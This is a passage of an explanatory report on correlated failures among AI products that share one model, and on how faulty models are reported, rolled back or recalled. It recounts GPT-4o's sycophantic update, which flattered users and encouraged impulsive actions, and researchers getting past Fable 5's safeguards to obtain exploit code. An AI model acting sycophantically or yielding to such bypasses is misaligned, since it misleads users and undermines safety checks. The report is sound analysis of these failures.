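Different models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rose and fell exactly together. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which would make the models look more alike on those questions.

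These results show that products built on different models already fail together more often than they would by chance. The added risk from sharing a model is the overlap in failures beyond that baseline.

### Wrong answers from the same model

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured that extra overlap directly. They gave pairs of AI agents simple retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and scored the results with ordinary code. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B, while the second ran the same model, a smaller model from Mistral, or Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each pairing had 6,000 tasks, and the researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance.

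| Second agent's model | Both failed | Expected if independent | Both failed, as a share of tasks that either failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90% |
| Ministral 8B (same company) | 38.2% | 19.9% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B (different company) | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79% |

Failures overlapped most between two copies of the same model. Ministral's overlap looks lower than Gemma's mainly because Ministral was weaker and often failed alone. The odds ratio corrects for this by dividing the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has not. It was 784 for the same model, about 131 for Ministral and about 107 for Gemma. The difference between Ministral and Gemma was too small to be conclusive, so changing the model reduced shared failures, but changing the company made no reliable difference.

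In these tests the second agent worked from the first agent's output, so the first agent's errors could have caused the second's. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore ran smaller tests in which the agents never saw each other's work. Two copies of the same model still both failed 83 percent of the tasks that either failed, compared with 62 to 64 percent for pairs of different models.

Under the beta-factor formula, the figures in the table correspond to a β of roughly 0.95 for two copies of the same model and 0.88 for Mistral with Gemma. Both are far above the usual range for redundant equipment, and most of the overlap in failures remains when the two models are different. Some tasks were probably too hard for any model of this size.

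It is unclear how far this extends to the models in commercial products. The agents failed nearly 40 percent of their tasks, and companies would not sell a product that failed that often. When the much stronger Grok 4.5 replaced the first agent, it failed less than 2 percent of the time, and it and Mistral both failed on 29 percent of the tasks that either failed. The experiment did not include two copies of a strong model. It also tested two agents in one system, whereas two companies' products would have different instructions and safeguards.

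Kim and colleagues simulated what happens when many companies rely on one model. Each firm used an AI model to rank the same applicants against the same job description, then interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms instead chose applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview at any firm. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same people, and the other 75 percent would get no interview.

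Researchers call this reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the main theoretical result, from Kleinberg and Raghavan in 2021: an algorithm can look like the best choice to each user while its correlated failures leave society worse off. Kim and colleagues found more mixed effects in a simulated job market. When each firm could hire only one person, a single shared model gave the hired applicants jobs they liked more, because the few applicants it favoured could choose among many offers. Firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model and best when they used the latest model from each AI company, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. Accuracy can therefore be worth some loss of diversity, much as pooled testing can make a shared part worth its risk.

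### What each product adds

Products built on the same model are rarely as alike as the copies of the model they use. Each company writes its own instructions, or prompt, and may fine-tune the model by training it further on its own data. It can add filters for inputs and outputs, and it may keep using an older version after others have updated. Any of these might block or alter an inherited fault. If each of the 100 products had an independent 50% chance of blocking it, a fault in the shared model would affect about 50 products instead of 100. That would halve the expected harm, but about 50 products would still be defective at once, which would practically never happen if their parts were independent.

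The best protection against shared failures is probably software that does not use the model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents each build a portfolio and another agent acts as chief investment officer. If all of them use one language model, its errors could turn the 21 methods into "a single hidden bet". But each agent calls a conventional mathematical method to build its portfolio, and different methods give different results whatever the model does. The main danger is in the steps where the agents judge each other's work. This argument is based on the system's design, and the paper proposes testing it by rerunning the system with a mix of models.

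There is less reason to expect different prompts to keep products on the same model from failing together. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others in which changing the prompt or the amount of randomness did not make one model's code as varied as its training code. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) leaves open whether two agents on the same model can check each other well enough if only their information differs.

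Further training may also leave many errors in place. Kim and colleagues' data include a version of Meta's Llama that can process images and was built on a related text-only model. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. This figure covers only questions both got wrong, so it does not measure how many errors the extra training removed.

Two models can also be closely related without outsiders knowing. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A customer who bought both as a safeguard would have gained almost nothing on those questions, though the match does not prove that one model was built on the other.

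A filter or checker that runs on the same model as the product it checks may miss the errors it is meant to catch. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It often inflated scores even more for models from its own company. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) warns that such errors look like successful checks to the person in charge, because every agent agrees and none reports a problem.

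Products built on different models can still fail together if the models read the same bad information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives the examples of a corrupted search index and a shared software tool. A hospital that checked one model's answer against another's would still get two wrong answers if both models read a patient's allergy information from the same faulty record.

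### Latent defects

Tests of correlated errors count mistakes that a model already makes. They may miss a latent defect, because every product passes until the conditions that trigger it arise. The carmakers' heat tests missed Takata's defect for the same reason.

In 2025 Anthropic found defects of this kind in the software that ran its models, though not in the models themselves. Between August and early September, "three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's response quality", according to the company, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). InfoQ (2025) describes each one. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers, including 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The second was a faulty setting that corrupted the output of three models. The third, a latent bug in the compiler that translates code into instructions for the chips, affected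 Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

These faults affected some users more than others. Anthropic runs Claude on several types of chip and reported that "each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates". The differences limited the damage from any one bug but made the reports confusing, because no single cause seemed to explain them all.

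## How a faulty AI model can be traced, corrected or withdrawn

Anthropic could fix its three bugs without asking customers to do anything because Claude is a hosted model, which runs on servers where its provider can change or withdraw it. Carmakers had to get each car to a dealer. Repairing a hosted model is often the quickest part of a recall. Before that, someone has to do the harder work of reporting the fault, tracing it to the shared model and telling the companies that depend on it.

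### Reporting a fault and tracing it to the model

People who find a fault in an AI product have many places to report it, but few of them work together. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve reporting systems run by AI developers, cybersecurity bodies and public databases of AI failures, and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers did not know they could report faults to OpenAI or Anthropic, or which channel to use for which fault. One of OpenAI's forms has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Only three of the twelve systems allow anonymous reports.

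Eight of the twelve have some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but recipients do not pass reports on by default. A person who finds a fault that affects several companies' models therefore has to report it to each company separately.

Reports also tend to lack the details engineers need to find the cause. Claude comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user is located. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box, and someone using a downstream product may not even know the name. A report without a version number causes much the same problem as the incomplete serial numbers did in Toyota's 2014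 recall.

Longpre and colleagues propose FLARE-AI, an open-source form with six required fields. Someone reporting a fault fills it in once and can send the result, in a standard machine-readable format, to several developers, coordinators and databases. This would avoid a lot of duplicated effort. But the form is voluntary, and it cannot make a company investigate a fault or disclose one it has found itself.

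Only China and the European Union had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office. California and New York were considering bills at the time and have since passed them.

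Wei and Heim also looked at how nine safety-critical industries collect reports, and found that a single system rarely serves both learning and punishment, because companies will not volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. They also found that the evidence is usually scattered. The US aviation regulator's records cover an estimated 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, but they draw on at least ten systems besides the main one. Evidence of a fault in a foundation model could be just as scattered. A bank might notice strange answers from its chat assistant while a hospital notices errors in its notes, and neither would know about the other's problem.

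After finding the fault, the developer has to work out which products are affected. *When the Model Retires* (2026) describes one project that extends the kind of map Bommasani and colleagues proposed, charting dependencies among thousands of open-source applications, models and datasets. But such maps largely leave out products that use a model through an API, as most commercial products do. The developer knows its own API customers because it bills them. It may know less about companies that reach the model through a cloud provider, and it usually has no way to contact the people who use those companies' products.

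### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The fault came from training. OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined changes to how the model used memory and newer data with an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

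OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak check on this fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, and training on the same signal had helped to cause the fault. This was a small common-mode failure, since training and testing had the same weakness.

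| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| 25 April | The release is complete |
| 27 April | OpenAI concludes that something is wrong and changes ChatGPT's system prompt late that night |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version |
| 29 April | Free users have the previous version, and paying users are due to get it later that day |

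The full reversal took about 24 hours, and the whole episode lasted five days. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, was faster, and OpenAI says it removed much of the harm. It could not remove all of the harm because sycophancy learned in training is embedded in the model's weights, as Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out in a comment quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

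The effect on other companies' products is less clear. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* do not mention the API in their entries for the update and its reversal. But developers could use chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI's documentation describes as the version currently running in ChatGPT. The Decoder reported on 26 April that this was still the case. Products that used this name therefore probably became sycophantic that weekend and recovered a few days later, without their makers changing anything. The new system prompt probably did not help them, since developers write their own. Products that used a dated version of GPT-4o should have been unaffected.

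Developers also had little warning. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the changes to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little detail. A company whose chatbot suddenly began to flatter customers might well have looked for the cause in its own code first.

OpenAI caught another bad update sooner. According to its notes, it withdrew a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. The monitoring caught this fault because it affected a measure OpenAI was already tracking.

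### Fixed versions and retired models

Developers can usually choose between a moving name and a fixed version. The name "gpt-4o" may refer to a newer model next month, while "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" always refers to the version from that date. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classes using only a moving name as a flaw in a program, because the provider can change the model's weights, prompts or safety filters without notice. Willison (2025) called chatgpt-4o-latest "risky to build software against" for the same reason, a month before the sycophantic update.

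A company that uses an unchanging version of a model can test each new model before switching to it. Companies will also switch at different times, so a bad update will reach a few products first, and the other companies may hear about it before they switch.

But when a provider corrects a fault in a new version of a model, every product on the old version keeps the fault until its maker switches. Some makers will take a long time. *When the Model Retires* cites research on Java programmers, who largely ignored warnings that code was outdated and never replaced most of it. Correcting a hosted model is then more like a car recall, in which the repair is ready but the owner has to bring the car in.

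A provider can force companies to switch to a new version of a hosted model by shutting down the old one. Every request to the old model then fails, whereas programmers who ignore a warning about an outdated code library can keep using their copy. The new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so companies have to test their products again. Ordinary software tests are poorly suited to this because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

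Sometimes a withdrawn model has no equivalent replacement. In March 2025, OpenAI said it planned to release a dated copy of the GPT-4o version then behind chatgpt-4o-latest, a name that pointed to different versions over time. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI removed that name in February 2026, and the newest dated copy was still the one from November 2024 when Wu wrote the paper. Companies that relied on GPT-4o's later behaviour in their products therefore had no way to keep it.

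ChatGPT's users had a similar experience with GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed in August 2025, restored after protests and retired in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Wu analysed 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep it, many of them about habits and attachments that people could not transfer to a newer model. Posts under a protest hashtag cannot show how many users felt this way, though OpenAI acknowledged that some needed more time to switch. The company had presented GPT-5 as less likely than GPT-4o to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. Unlike in an airbag recall, part of what OpenAI wanted to correct may therefore have been what these users wanted to keep.

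Providers have milder options than withdrawal. From September 2025, OpenAI could move a sensitive conversation to a different model partway through, regardless of which model the user had selected. Switching models this way protects people from a known weakness without breaking every product that uses the model. But it also changes the product without the user's agreement, and Wu found that the switching became part of the dispute.

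### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, keep and run. OpenAI released two in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that wanted to run models on their own equipment or with a hosting company. If a serious fault appeared in one of them, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask websites to stop offering the old one. But it could not alter or delete existing copies, and it would have no complete list of who had them. Some of those people would have trained the model further and published the result under another name.

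In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams set out what developers could do about a model that turned out to be dangerous after release, from restricting certain users or features to shutting it down. They advised developers to keep control over access to their models and to establish with customers beforehand that they might take such steps. They left out open models because restrictions on them would be largely unenforceable.

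A company with its own copy of an open-weight model can keep its product running even if the publisher suddenly withdraws the model. It can also look for a fault and try to correct it without waiting for the publisher. But many companies use open-weight models through a hosting service, which can replace or remove a model for all its customers at once.

### The US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

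In June 2026, the US government forced the withdrawal of two hosted models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later it received a letter ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

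Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for "all users in all regions", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over such a finding. Justin Hendrix called the episode "the Mythos recall" in a commentary the next day.

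The government did not publish the order or its reasons, so the explanation here comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

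Anthropic argued that this was a minor problem. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, who could get most of the same help from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre also judged the safeguards to be extremely strong, but the government has not published its own assessment of the risk.

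The repair was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests before the main model answers them. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and sends those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which made the restored product slightly less useful for some customers. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Fortune, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

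Switching the models off took hours, and restoring Fable 5 took nearly three weeks. The restoration was relatively quick because the fault was in the safeguards around the model, and Anthropic could add a new safeguard without retraining the model. The shutdown probably did limited damage to downstream products. Fable 5 was three days old and Anthropic's other models kept working, so most companies could return to whatever they had used the week before. The same order against a model that companies had built on for a year would have broken far more products.

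### Legal powers and liability

The order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Under this law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department often sends such letters about chip sales to China, but it had never sent one this broad about an AI model.

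Export law is poorly suited to recalls because it controls who may have a product and has no test for whether the product is safe. The letter was also private, so other developers could not learn from it what kind of fault might lead to the same order. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. In early December 2026 the United States had no such law, though members of Congress had proposed bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

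Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises to reduce a systemic risk legally binding. Although this is called a request, a provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

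The EU AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it returned, taken out of service or disabled. A provider can disable a hosted model, but for an open-weight model the Commission could only stop the publisher from distributing more copies in the EU.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives developers a financial reason to prevent faults. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defective software component makes a finished product defective and someone is hurt, the victim can claim against both the component's maker and the product's maker without proving negligence. The component's maker can avoid liability by showing that the defect came from the finished product's design or from the product maker's instructions. It cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared only after sale if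 the cause was its own update or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover a company's lost business, so a firm whose product stops working when a model becomes unavailable must rely on its contract with the provider. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects.
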